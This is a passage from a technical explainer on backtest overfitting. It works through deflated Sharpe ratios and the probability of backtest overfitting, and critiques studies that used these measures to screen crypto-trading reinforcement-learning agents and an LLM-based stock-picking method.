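Even if each cautious policy had an expected profit of 5% a year, the policy with the highest backtested profit would still nearly always be a reckless one, with an expected profit of zero. A random pick from the 50 would have an expected profit of 2.5%. This search does worse than chance even by expected profit, so it is reward hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong Goodhart.

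Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the same pattern in language models. If wrong answers have a lower average score than right ones but a wider spread, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse. They estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²]

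where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For the trading policies, with a 5-point difference in means and a 30-point difference in volatility, n* is about 1.01, so the reckless policies are ahead from the start. The formula is rough for small searches. It implies that the cautious policies would need a lead of 84 points a year to hold their own among 50 candidates, whereas the averages of the actual maximums put it at 59. Either figure is far beyond any real trading skill.

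Scoring by Sharpe ratio removes this advantage because it divides by volatility, so with no skill in the pool each family wins half the time. If the cautious policies have a true ratio of 0.5, they win about 76% of the time. But the best of 50 unskilled policies still shows a ratio of about 2.25, because dividing by volatility makes the effect of luck equal across policies but doesn't reduce it. Nor does it correct for differences in record length.

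A penalty for risk is less reliable. Suppose the score is profit minus c times volatility. With c = 1, the best reckless policy still scores 39 points on average, and the best cautious one scores 10. The two scores are equal only when c reaches about 2. With 1,000 policies in each family instead of 25, c must reach 3.2, so a penalty that works in a small search can fail in a larger one. Penalising only the losses that happened in the backtest is even weaker, because the winner is likely to be a policy that had few losses. Volatility is a better basis for a penalty because a year of daily returns is enough to estimate it to within about 5%.

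### Defects that more data would not cure

A search can also exploit errors in the backtest itself, which, like look-ahead leakage, don't shrink as records get longer.

Suppose a backtest leaves out trading costs for a strategy that trades heavily. If the strategy's daily standard deviation is 1% and it would pay 0.05% a day in costs, the omission raises its annualised Sharpe ratio by 0.05 × √252, or 0.79. The standard error in a one-year record is 1, so nobody would notice. A 25-year record reduces the standard error to 0.2, but the missing costs still add 0.79.

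If this strategy has a ratio of 0.6 before costs, its true ratio is −0.19. The same backtest would rank it above a strategy that rarely trades and has a true ratio of 0.3. More data makes that mistake more certain, because noise is less likely to reverse the backtest's 0.3-point gap in favor of the worse strategy. The proxy and the true reward now disagree even on average over all possible histories, so they are hackable under either reading of Skalse and colleagues' definition. Shrinkage doesn't help, since it assumes that errors average out to zero.

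*MadEvolve* treats this as the main risk when a language model rewrites the code that sizes positions and places orders. If the simulation ignores the effect of large orders on prices, the program will learn to take oversized positions, so the paper includes that effect in its profit calculation. Scoring by Sharpe ratio would only partly solve the problem. In a simulation without price effects, doubling every position leaves the ratio unchanged, so the score neither rewards nor penalizes large positions.

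Hidden tail risk falls between luck and a defect. Suppose a strategy that sells crash insurance earns 6% in a normal year with a volatility of 4%, but each year there is a 10% chance of a crash that costs it 60%. Its expected profit is zero. A five-year backtest has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of containing no crash, and would then show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5.

A long enough record would reveal the crashes, but few markets have one. Testing more strategies of the same kind on the same five years won't reveal them, because the crash is missing from every backtest. Arbuzov makes the general point that noise shared by every judge acts exactly like a shared bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. A correction for the number of trials may not catch the problem, since a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is above the luck threshold of 1.13 for 100 strategies over five years. Adjusting for skewness doesn't help either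 if the analyst estimates the skewness from the same five calm years.

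## The deflated Sharpe ratio worked through on one strategy

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares the winner of a search with the luck threshold and gives a number between 0 and 1. Bailey and López de Prado built it from their earlier probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which applies to one strategy and doesn't account for any search. The usual rule is to reject a strategy whose DSR is below 0.95. In their worked example, a strategy with an excellent backtest fails this test.

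### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The PSR is the confidence that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark, B:

PSR(B) = Φ(z)

z = (SR − B) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼(kurtosis − 1) × SR²)

T is the number of returns. SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, so daily returns need a daily ratio. B must be in the same units.

SR − B is the strategy's lead over the benchmark. The factor √(T − 1) gives that lead more weight when the record is longer, so four times as much data doubles z. The denominator adjusts the standard error for returns that aren't normal. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how fat the tails are) of 3, so the denominator becomes √(1 + SR²/2), which is barely above 1 for daily data. If SR is positive, negative skewness and fat tails both increase the denominator and reduce z. Φ then converts z into a probability.

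Bailey and López de Prado's strategy has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 daily returns, about five years. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, as they might if it sold crash insurance. The daily ratio is 2.5/√252, or 0.1575. The expression under the square root in the denominator is then

1 + 0.472 + 0.056 = 1.528

The skewness term, 0.472, is about eight times the kurtosis term. The square root of 1.528 is 1.236, so the standard error is almost a quarter larger than the simple 1/√T.

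With a benchmark of zero, z = 0.1575 × 35.34 / 1.236 = 4.50, and the PSR is 0.999997. If this were the only strategy anyone had tried, that would be very strong evidence that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero.

### Adding the search

But the strategy was the best of 100. The DSR is the PSR with the luck threshold as its benchmark:

SR0 = √V × K(N)

K(N) is the expected largest of N standard normal draws, from the earlier calculation for worthless strategies. *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) calls this result the "false strategy theorem". V is the variance of the measured Sharpe ratios across the trials. For worthless strategies with y years of data each, V would be about 1/y, but the DSR uses the variance observed in the search. In the example, V is 0.5 in annualised units.

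K(100) is 2.53, so the annualised threshold is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. The formula needs a daily figure, which is 1.79/√252, or 0.1127. The strategy's lead is 0.1575 − 0.1127 = 0.0448, and

z = 0.0448 × 35.34/1.236 = 1.28

DSR = Φ(1.28) = 0.90

The strategy fails, despite a ratio of 2.5 over five years.

Mixing annual and daily units can give a badly wrong result without raising an error. V is a variance, so converting it from annual to daily means dividing by 252, not √252. Putting the annual figures 2.5 and 1.79 into the formula with T = 1,250 gives a z of 5.3 and a DSR of practically 1. Using the daily ratio with the annual V gives a DSR of practically 0. The documentation for *deflated_sharpe_ratio* in the Python library fynance warns about the first mistake. The function's default V is 1 per period, which for 100 trials on daily data implies an annualised luck threshold of about 40, so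 users need to supply their own.

When trials trade at different frequencies, López de Prado and Lewis annualise every Sharpe ratio, measure the variance, and then divide that variance by the number of returns per year of the chosen strategy.

### Which input matters most

The following table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Annualised luck threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 0.900 |
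| 10 trials instead of 100 | 1.11 | 0.994 |
| 50 trials | 1.61 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 trials | 2.30 | 0.639 |
| Normal returns | 1.79 | 0.942 |
| Ten years of data | 1.79 | 0.965 |
| V = 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.987 |
| V = 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.993 |
| V = 1 | 2.53 | 0.478 |

The strategy would still narrowly fail with normal returns or with half as many trials, although it would pass with 45 trials. Halving V would make it pass easily. Halving V lowers the threshold by as much as cutting the search from 100 trials to about 16, because K(N) grows slowly with N while √V multiplies the whole threshold.

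The variance of Sharpe ratios across trials (V) deserves at least as much attention as the number of trials (N), which people who discuss the DSR usually worry about because researchers can hide it. At V = 0.5, the strategy still passes after a search of up to 45 trials. At V = 0.2, which is what luck alone would produce over five years, it passes after up to about 2,900.

### Reading a DSR of 0.90

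The 0.90 in the example is the chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly 1.79 would show a measured ratio below 2.5. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the strategy is good.

The chance that the winning strategy is good depends on how many of the candidates were good, so it can't be read from the DSR alone. If all 100 candidates traded on random numbers, the winner would have no chance of being good, whatever its DSR, whereas a winner with a DSR of 0.40 would probably be good if most candidates were. The DSR therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post that runs this example in code, that the strategy has a 90% chance of a positive Sharpe ratio and a 10% chance of earning nothing. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) makes the same mistake when it reads its own DSR as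 a "40% chance" that the true ratio is above zero.

Bayes' rule shows how much the mix of candidates matters. Suppose a fraction w of the strategies that reach a test are worthless. The test passes a worthless strategy with probability α and a good one with probability p, called its power. Among the strategies that pass, the share that are worthless is

wα / (wα + (1 − w)p)

skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a software guide to the March 2026 version of *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* by López de Prado and colleagues, gives figures for a hedge fund with 24 monthly returns. At α = 5%, the test has a power of 0.589 if a good fund's true ratio is 0.5 a month, or 1.73 a year. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

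| Share of tested strategies that are worthless | Share of passing strategies that are worthless |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 89% |

The same test result can therefore be strong evidence for a fund with a long-established approach and weak evidence for a rule found by automated search. With two years of data, the test would also miss 41% of funds with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.73, even though that ratio is exceptional.

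The DSR does not forecast live performance either. A strategy tested alone over 40 years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, would have a PSR above 0.999 against zero. That is higher than the 0.90 of the strategy with a ratio of 2.5, but few investors would expect the 40-year strategy to earn more. A high DSR also doesn't protect against a change in the market or a broken simulation. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) planted a strategy that used future prices, and it passed.

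### Luck and skill in V

The most serious criticism of the DSR is that V comes from the search itself. As Pav notes, the spread of measured ratios reflects skill as well as luck. In the worked example, luck should contribute about 0.2 to V. If the 100 trials are independent and all have five-year records, a V of 0.5 is far too large to come from luck alone, so the example's numbers are inconsistent with the assumption that every strategy is worthless.

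The meaning of the other 0.3 depends on which strategies produced it. Suppose half of the 100 have true ratios of zero and the other half have true ratios of −1.1, because they trade too often and lose money on costs. V is then about 0.5 and the luck threshold is 1.79. But the money-losing strategies almost never have the highest score, and the best of the 50 with true ratios of zero should score only about 1.02. By including the money-losing strategies, the researcher has made the test much harder for a good strategy to pass.

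Suppose instead that the pool is very good, with true ratios normally distributed around zero with a variance of 0.3. The winner's true ratio would average about 1.06, and its measured ratio about 1.77. This measured ratio is almost exactly the luck threshold, so a typical winner would have a DSR of around 0.5, and an investor who followed the 0.95 rule would reject it.

López de Prado and Lewis answer complaints of this sort by arguing that investors should err on the strict side, because funding a worthless strategy loses money, whereas missing a good one only forgoes a gain. Managers have the opposite incentive, because they share in the gains from a false discovery but not in the losses. This is a fair argument for a strict test, but not for one whose strictness depends on how many terrible strategies someone included. López de Prado and Lewis also warned, in an abstract reproduced in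 Quantpedia's *Are Currently Used Significance Levels for Investment Strategies Too Strict?*, that a very low false positive rate can mean missing a large share of the good investments.

Another option is to calculate V from theory. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used (1 + SR²/2)/(T − 1), the variance that luck alone would produce with normal returns, because most of its recorded trials were things like prediction errors, which have no Sharpe ratio. In the worked example, this formula would give a V of about 0.2 and raise the DSR from 0.90 to 0.99. An analyst who can pick either version after seeing the results can decide whether the strategy passes, so the analyst needs to choose before seeing them.

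Pav would rather estimate the winner's true ratio than test it. The method is James–Stein shrinkage, which is closely related to the shrinkage formula in the previous section but works out the amount of shrinkage from the scores themselves:

estimate = average + s × (winner's ratio − average)

s = 1 − (N − 2) × luck variance / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If s is negative, it is set to zero. In the worked example, the luck variance is 0.2 and the sum of squares is 99 × 0.5, so s is about 0.6. If the 100 ratios average zero, the estimate for the winner is 1.5, which is well below 2.5 but still very attractive. This estimate uses the same basic information as the DSR.

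Pav compared such estimates over 60,000 simulated searches that varied in size, record length and spread of skill. A score of 1 meant that an estimate ranked the winners of different searches perfectly by their true ratios, and 0 meant no relationship. James–Stein scored 0.57, subtracting the expected maximum scored 0.45, and the raw Sharpe ratio scored 0.15. When the strategies in a search had correlations between 0.75 and 0.9, the raw ratio did better than James–Stein, scoring 0.32 against 0.22. Shrinkage is also inaccurate when skill isn't spread evenly around the average. In the pool with 50 money-losing strategies, it would give the typical winner a ratio of about 0.4, although the true ratio is zero.

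### The error rate behind the 0.95 rule

López de Prado and Lewis write that a DSR above 0.95 rejects, at the 5% significance level, the hypothesis that a strategy is worthless. At that level, if every strategy in a search is worthless, the best one should pass one time in twenty. The DSR's actual false positive rate is usually much lower.

Suppose a search tests 100 independent worthless strategies, each with five years of normally distributed returns. V is 0.2 and the luck threshold is 1.13. To reach a DSR of 0.95, the best strategy must beat the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, which takes a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.87. A worthless strategy gets that far in about one search in 670. A cut-off of 1.47 would give the intended false positive rate of one search in twenty.

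The mismatch arises because the DSR combines the average of a maximum with the standard error of a single ratio. The largest of 100 standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 1 for a single draw, so the formula allows for more noise than the winner's score has.

Correlation between the trials changes the error rate. If every pair of those 100 strategies has a correlation of 0.9, their ratios are closer together and V falls to 0.02, which lowers the threshold to 0.36. All 100 can still be lucky at once, but the formula's extra allowance for noise now covers that shared luck. The winner passes about 4% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. A DSR of 0.95 can therefore correspond to quite different error rates in different searches.

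The 2026 version of *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* appears to address the mismatch. As skills.sh summarises it, the revised DSR divides the winner's lead by the standard deviation of the maximum. For 100 independent worthless strategies, this gives a false positive rate of about 6%, close to the intended rate. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the maximum would be √0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.30 in annual units. The winner's lead of 0.71 is then 2.3 standard deviations, and its DSR rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so the best-known example of a strategy that fails the DSR would pass the revised version.

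However, the revision depends more heavily on the trials being independent. If an analyst applied it to the raw trials of 100 worthless strategies correlated at 0.9, the best one would pass about 40% of the time, because the revision no longer allows for luck that the strategies share. The analyst has to reduce the trials to an effective number of independent ones first.

Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, points out that standard corrections for multiple tests limit false positives only when every strategy in the search is bad. A search that includes good strategies can still pick a bad one. Pav's alternative limits how often a bad winner passes in either case. It depends on the gap between the winner and the runner-up, so it works well when one strategy is far ahead of the rest, but a winner that is nearly tied with another strategy hardly ever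 passes, even if both are excellent.

Pav thinks the share of worthless strategies among those that pass matters more than either error rate. López de Prado and Lewis prefer to control the chance of even one false positive, since an investor usually sees only the best strategy from a search. They compare this to a carmaker that builds one car of each model for everyone to drive, where a low average defect rate wouldn't help the drivers if their car were defective.

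### Serial correlation and the revised PSR

The original PSR leaves out serial correlation, the tendency of one period's return to resemble the last. López de Prado and Lewis defended the formula by citing work that they said extended it to returns that are not independent. However, *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) derives an approximate distribution for the measured ratio when returns are both non-normal and serially correlated, and describes this as solving a long-standing open problem.

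If the correlation between one return and the next is ρ, the leading 1 under the square root becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and the other two terms grow by smaller factors. With ρ = 0.2, the leading term is 1.5. In the worked example, a daily serial correlation of 0.1 lowers the original DSR from 0.90 to 0.88, and one of 0.2 lowers it to 0.86. These changes are small compared with the effect of V, but they could change the conclusion in a borderline case. Negative serial correlation raises the DSR.

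Returns can also be uncorrelated and still have runs of calm and turbulent days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the standard error under GARCH, a common model of such runs.

A less obvious revision makes the PSR more lenient. The original formula calculates the standard error at the measured ratio, while the 2026 version calculates it at the benchmark, because the test starts by assuming that the benchmark is the true ratio. The skewness and kurtosis terms vanish when the benchmark is zero. The hedge fund in the skills.sh example has a monthly ratio of 0.456, a skewness of −2.4, a kurtosis of 10.2 and a serial correlation of 0.2. Its PSR is 0.966 under the new formula, which passes. The original formula gives 0.913 even without counting serial correlation.

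The new approach is more consistent as a hypothesis test, but when the benchmark is zero, it gives a fund with a history of crashes the same PSR as a fund with smooth returns and the same Sharpe ratio. The difference between the funds affects only the power of the test. Both versions also rely on a normal approximation, which may be poor with only 24 observations from such a skewed distribution.

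### When nobody knows N

Even if every trial is recorded, counting them all overstates N when the trials are correlated, so López de Prado and Lewis group similar strategies into clusters and use the number of clusters as N.

An investor who has no record of the number of trials can instead calculate the largest number at which the strategy would still pass, which is 45 in the worked example. If the strategy came from an optimiser that tried thousands of settings, the investor can tell that it fails without an exact count. The limit still depends on V, though, which an outsider is no more likely to know than the number of trials.

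The 2026 framework offers a cut-off that doesn't depend on N, the number of trials. If the investor has estimated the share of good candidates correctly, testing more candidates doesn't change the probability that one with a given score is good. The investor chooses an acceptable share of worthless strategies among those that pass, say 5%, and uses Bayes' rule to find the Sharpe ratio that achieves it. Suppose good strategies have a true ratio of 1, the rest have zero, and each has five years of normal returns. If one candidate in ten is good, the cut-off is a measured ratio of 1.35. If only one in a hundred is good, it rises to 1.88.

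That replaces an unknown count with an unknown share of good strategies, and the share may be even harder to estimate. *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (López de Prado and Fabozzi, 2026) proves that in-sample statistics alone can't reveal the share of false discoveries when researchers report only the winners of a search. An investor would need other evidence, such as a record of failed ideas or the performance of earlier strategies on new data.

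## The probability of backtest overfitting, and an attempt to screen crypto-trading agents with it

The deflated Sharpe ratio relies on a formula for how lucky the best of N strategies is likely to be. Someone who has kept the returns of every candidate can measure the effect of selection more directly, by choosing a winner on half of the record and seeing how it ranks on the other half. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) proposed repeating this over many different splits of the record, a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV). CSCV estimates the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), the chance that the in-sample winner ranks below the median candidate out of sample.

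### How the procedure works

1. Put the returns in a matrix with one row per day and one column per candidate. Each row must cover the same date for every candidate.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. In each split, the chosen blocks are the in-sample data and the rest are the out-of-sample data.
4. Score every candidate on both halves, and find the in-sample winner.
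5. Rank that winner among all N candidates out of sample, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get the relative rank, ω.
6. Calculate the logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). It is negative if the winner fell below the median and positive if it stayed above.
7. PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

The score can be the Sharpe ratio or any other measure that makes sense on half of the data. Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 blocks for most purposes, which gives 12,870 splits. With four years of daily returns, each block covers three months, which is long enough to keep most short-term patterns intact.

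A small example with four blocks and three candidates can be done by hand. The score is total profit, in percentage points.

| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

| In-sample blocks | Winner and its profit | Winner's out-of-sample profit | Out-of-sample rank | λ |
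|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 9 | −5 | 1 (worst) | −1.10 |
| 1 and 3 | B, 5 | 5 | 3 (best) | 1.10 |
| 1 and 4 | B, 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2 and 3 | B, 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2 and 4 | B, 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 3 and 4 | B, 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the six logits are zero or less, so PBO is 33%. In the first split, A wins in sample on its two good blocks and then comes last out of sample. In the last split, B earns 5 points in both halves but drops from first to second because A's two good blocks are now out of sample. Second of three is the median, so this split counts towards PBO. With an even number of candidates, no rank falls exactly on the median.

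### Rank among the candidates, whatever they earn

Subtracting 4 points from every entry in the matrix, as if each candidate had an extra cost in every block, lowers every two-block total by 8. The ranks stay the same, so PBO is still 33%, but the winner now loses money out of sample in all six splits instead of one. A low PBO only means that the winner usually beats the median of the strategies tried, so Bailey and colleagues report the probability of loss separately.

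Conversely, if all the candidates have the same excellent true Sharpe ratio, the choice among them is pure luck and PBO averages about 50%, even though any of them would be a good investment.

PBO also depends on how bad the losing candidates are. The previous section's search included 50 worthless strategies and 50 that lost money on trading costs. The money-losing ones made the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) too strict, but they make PBO too lenient. Without them, PBO would average about 50%. With them, the median candidate is poor, and on a five-year record a winner with no skill would fall below it in only about 19% of splits. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues warn researchers not to add trials that are "doomed to fail." They also warn against hiding trials that someone ran.

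Missing costs and look-ahead leakage inflate results in both halves of every split, so PBO doesn't detect them. Bailey and colleagues advise against searching for the strategy or method with the lowest PBO, because that search would overfit PBO itself.

### How well it did in its authors' tests

Bailey and colleagues first tried CSCV on simulated candidates, giving all but one a Sharpe ratio of zero and varying the ratio of the remaining one.

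| Ratio of the remaining candidate | 100 candidates, 1,000 days | 200 candidates, 1,000 days | 100 candidates, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

PBO falls with more data or a better candidate and rises with more competitors, as it should, but its values in the simulations are misleading. If every candidate is worthless, the in-sample winner is equally likely to have any rank out of sample, so PBO should average about 50%. The simulations gave 100% because the authors adjusted each series to have exactly the intended Sharpe ratio over the whole record. A worthless candidate that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other, as in their earlier random-walk simulations.

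The example in CRAN's *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the guide to an R package, has the same problem. It re-centres 100 random series in this way and gets a PBO of 1. The guide attributes this to all the trials having the same performance, but equal performance alone would give about 50%. A user who learned from this example to expect a PBO near 1 for noise might find 50% fairly encouraging, even though a worthless search produces that result.

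Bailey and colleagues also compared CSCV's estimates with a theoretical calculation, over many combinations of record length, number of candidates and skill. The average error was 2.1 percentage points. In the worst case, CSCV gave 24.7% where the calculation gave 14.8%, and nearly all the errors were on the cautious side. The calculation assumed the same re-centring, though, so this accuracy may not hold for ordinary returns.

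Their test on calendar rules is more convincing. For the search described earlier, in which the best of 8,800 monthly trading rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 on a random walk, they got a PBO of 55%. The winners' in-sample ratios ranged from 1 to 2.2, but 53% of their out-of-sample ratios were negative. They then added a real seasonal effect to a second random series by raising returns on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule's ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but PBO fell to 13%. So CSCV distinguished a real effect from a false one when the Sharpe ratios looked similar, although they tested only one series of each kind.

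A PBO estimate is much less precise than the number of splits suggests. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 16 blocks give a standard error below half a percentage point, but their calculation treats all 12,870 splits as independent. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that the same blocks appear repeatedly in the out-of-sample data, so the results are highly correlated. They also dispute the claim that CSCV preserves time order. In the small example, choosing blocks 1 and 4 puts two distant periods next to each other, and the out-of-sample data come before some of the data used to choose the winner.

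### Screening agents that trade cryptocurrencies

Gort and colleagues used PBO to decide which trained agents to trust. Their data were five-minute prices for ten cryptocurrencies from February to June 2022. They trained and validated the agents on the first 87 days and tested them on the last 58, from 1 May to 27 June. The crypto market crashed twice during the test period.

They trained agents with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. Each algorithm had six hyperparameters, such as learning rate and network width, with 2,700 possible combinations. They tried 50 combinations per algorithm, because 50 random draws have about a 92% chance of including at least one from the best 5%. This is a sensible way to find good settings, but it also gives each algorithm 50 chances to do well by luck.

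To score one setting, they cut the training period into five blocks, trained an agent on three of them and validated it on the other two. They did this for all ten ways of choosing the blocks and averaged the results. That makes 500 training runs per algorithm. The study describes no gap between neighbouring training and validation blocks, which purged cross-validation would add. They then used the best setting to train a new agent on the whole training period.

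For comparison, they also chose PPO settings in two conventional ways. The walk-forward method trains on one period and validates on the next. K-fold cross-validation, here with five folds, validates on each fifth of the data in turn after training on the rest.

To estimate PBO, they averaged each setting's validation returns into one series and put the 50 series side by side in a matrix. They cut the matrix into 14 blocks, which gives 3,432 splits, and rejected any agent with a PBO of 10% or more.

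| Agent | PBO | Decision | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% |
| PPO, k-fold | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |

An equal-weight portfolio of the ten coins lost 47.8% over the same period, and a broad cryptocurrency index lost 50.8%. Gort and colleagues concluded that less overfitted agents earned higher returns than more overfitted ones, and that PPO was the best.

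### Did the screen pick better agents?

The table gives little support for the first conclusion. The rejected walk-forward agent lost less than two of the three accepted agents. The accepted agents lost less on average than the rejected ones, 49.9% compared with 54.4%, but only because of PPO. The other two accepted agents lost 57.3% on average. The k-fold agent had almost the same PBO as PPO but lost 20 percentage points more, so a lower PBO doesn't explain why PPO did better.

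The five agents form ten pairs, and in seven of them the agent with the lower PBO had the higher return. If PBO were unrelated to returns, seven or more pairs would still fit this pattern 24% of the time. Five agents are too few to show a relationship unless it is nearly perfect.

It isn't clear why there should be a strong relationship. The PBO of TD3 compares the best TD3 settings with the median TD3 setting. It doesn't show whether TD3 is better than PPO, because the two were never in the same matrix. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that the method applies only to choosing one strategy from several. Gort and colleagues define backtest overfitting as an agent learning accidental patterns in its training data, but their PBO measures whether the choice of hyperparameters was reliable. The agent they finally tested was also newly trained, so its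 results depended partly on chance in that training run, which had no column in the matrix.

Some of the settings may have been bad enough to lower PBO, as the money-losing strategies did in the earlier example. The learning rates ranged from 0.000005 to 0.03, a factor of 6,000. An agent at the bottom of that range may hardly learn, and one at the top may never settle on a policy. If the sweep included many such agents, the median would have been easy to beat.

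The averaging could also make PBO too low. Each validation set joined two of the five blocks, and averaging the ten sets mixed different dates in the same row. If the blocks stayed in date order, the second, third and fourth blocks each contributed to both halves of the average series, so days from these blocks could appear in both the in-sample and out-of-sample data of the same split. If agents with the same setting made similar trades on the same day, matching rows in the two halves would have a correlation of about one third. The in-sample winner would then look more consistent than it was, which would lower PBO. The walk-forward agent had only one validation period and needed no averaging, so its higher PBO may partly reflect that difference in method.

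The test lasted only 58 days, and two crashes dominated it. Over 58 days, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 2.5. In a market that loses half its value, the agent that holds the most cash tends to do best. PPO's returns were about half as volatile as the equal-weight portfolio's. An investor who put 48% of the money into that portfolio and kept the rest in cash would have had roughly the same volatility as PPO and lost only about a quarter of the money, less than PPO lost.

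The agents also traded using a rule based on data from the test period. They stopped buying and sold everything whenever an index of cryptocurrency volatility went above 90.1. Gort and colleagues set that threshold at the index's average level during the crashes of 6–12 May and 9–15 June, so nobody trading on 1 May could have known it. This look-ahead leakage makes the comparison with the equal-weight portfolio and the benchmark index unreliable, because neither of them used the stop. It is less of a problem for comparisons among the agents, though the stop would have given the most help to agents that would otherwise have been heavily invested during the crashes.

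### Why a 10% cut-off is not a 10% error rate

Gort and colleagues describe their screen as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that an agent is not overfitted, meaning that its true PBO is below 10%. They then call this 10% the significance level, and write that it allows a 10% probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. This conflates the PBO they are willing to accept with how often the screen should reject an agent that is not overfitted.

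Suppose an agent's true PBO, over many possible market histories, is 9.9%. By their definition it is not overfitted. An estimate from one history is about as likely to be too high as too low, so the screen would wrongly reject this agent roughly half the time. To keep the error rate to 10%, the screen would have to reject only agents whose estimated PBO exceeded 10% by a margin that depends on how much the estimate varies between histories. CSCV uses only one history, so it doesn't measure that variation. A group of equally skilled settings would fail the screen even more often, since its PBO averages about 50%.

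An investor probably cares more about the opposite mistake, accepting the winner of a worthless search. With only two worthless candidates, we can calculate the rate of this mistake exactly. Let D be the gap between their scores over the whole record, and d the change in that gap from one half to the other. The same candidate wins both halves if D is larger than d in absolute value. For independent, normally distributed returns, D and d have the same distribution, so the PBO, which here is the share of splits in which the winner changes, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. One worthless search in ten would therefore have a PBO below 10%.

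That matches the nominal rate, but only for two candidates. With 50 independent candidates, PBO falls below 10% only if one or two lucky ones dominate almost every split, which happens in roughly fewer than one search in a hundred. Settings of the same algorithm are correlated, so the real rate is probably in between, and very bad settings would raise it. Gort and colleagues justify the cut-off by noting that the winner's relative rank is uniformly distributed. For a worthless search that is true on average, but it implies an average PBO of 50% and doesn't show how often such a search would pass the 10% cut-off.

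Bailey and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion. They wrote that it is customary to reject models with a PBO above 5%, "in accordance with standard applications of the Neyman-Pearson framework", the usual theory of hypothesis tests. With that threshold, the screen would have rejected all five crypto agents, including PPO.

### Other uses on trading systems that learn

The crypto study was an early attempt to apply PBO to reinforcement-learning agents, though researchers had already used it on other learning-based trading systems. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) used it to assess learned strategies. *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies* (2019) estimated it for an algorithm that learns from a set of technical trading rules, but ran the same algorithm on separate periods of history and treated each period as a trial. CSCV requires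 each row of its matrix to cover the same dates in every column, whereas each column here covers a different period. A column that ranks first in both halves therefore shows a period when the algorithm did well, which a trader can't select because it has already ended.

*Dynamic Datasets and Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relied on paper trading rather than backtests to evaluate its agents, because backtests are prone to leakage and overfitting. In paper trading, agents place simulated orders at live prices. Each day, the system retrained an agent on recent data and let it trade the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index until the market closed. Future prices can't leak into this test, but it covered only seven trading days, from 1 to 12 September 2022, so the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio would be about 6.

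*Alpha-R1* (2025) reports both PBO and the DSR. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to choose each day which trading signals to use for picking stocks. The test covered four groups of stocks in 2025. The PBO matrix also included the rival methods' returns. The DSRs below use the paper's upper estimate of the number of trials, 158 for the two large-company groups and 101 for the others.

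| Stocks | PBO | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 (large Chinese companies) | 13.3% | 0.85 |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | 4.9% | 0.66 |
| CSI 1000 (smaller Chinese companies) | 5.7% | 0.41 |
| Russell 2000 (smaller US companies) | 1.6% | 0.39 |

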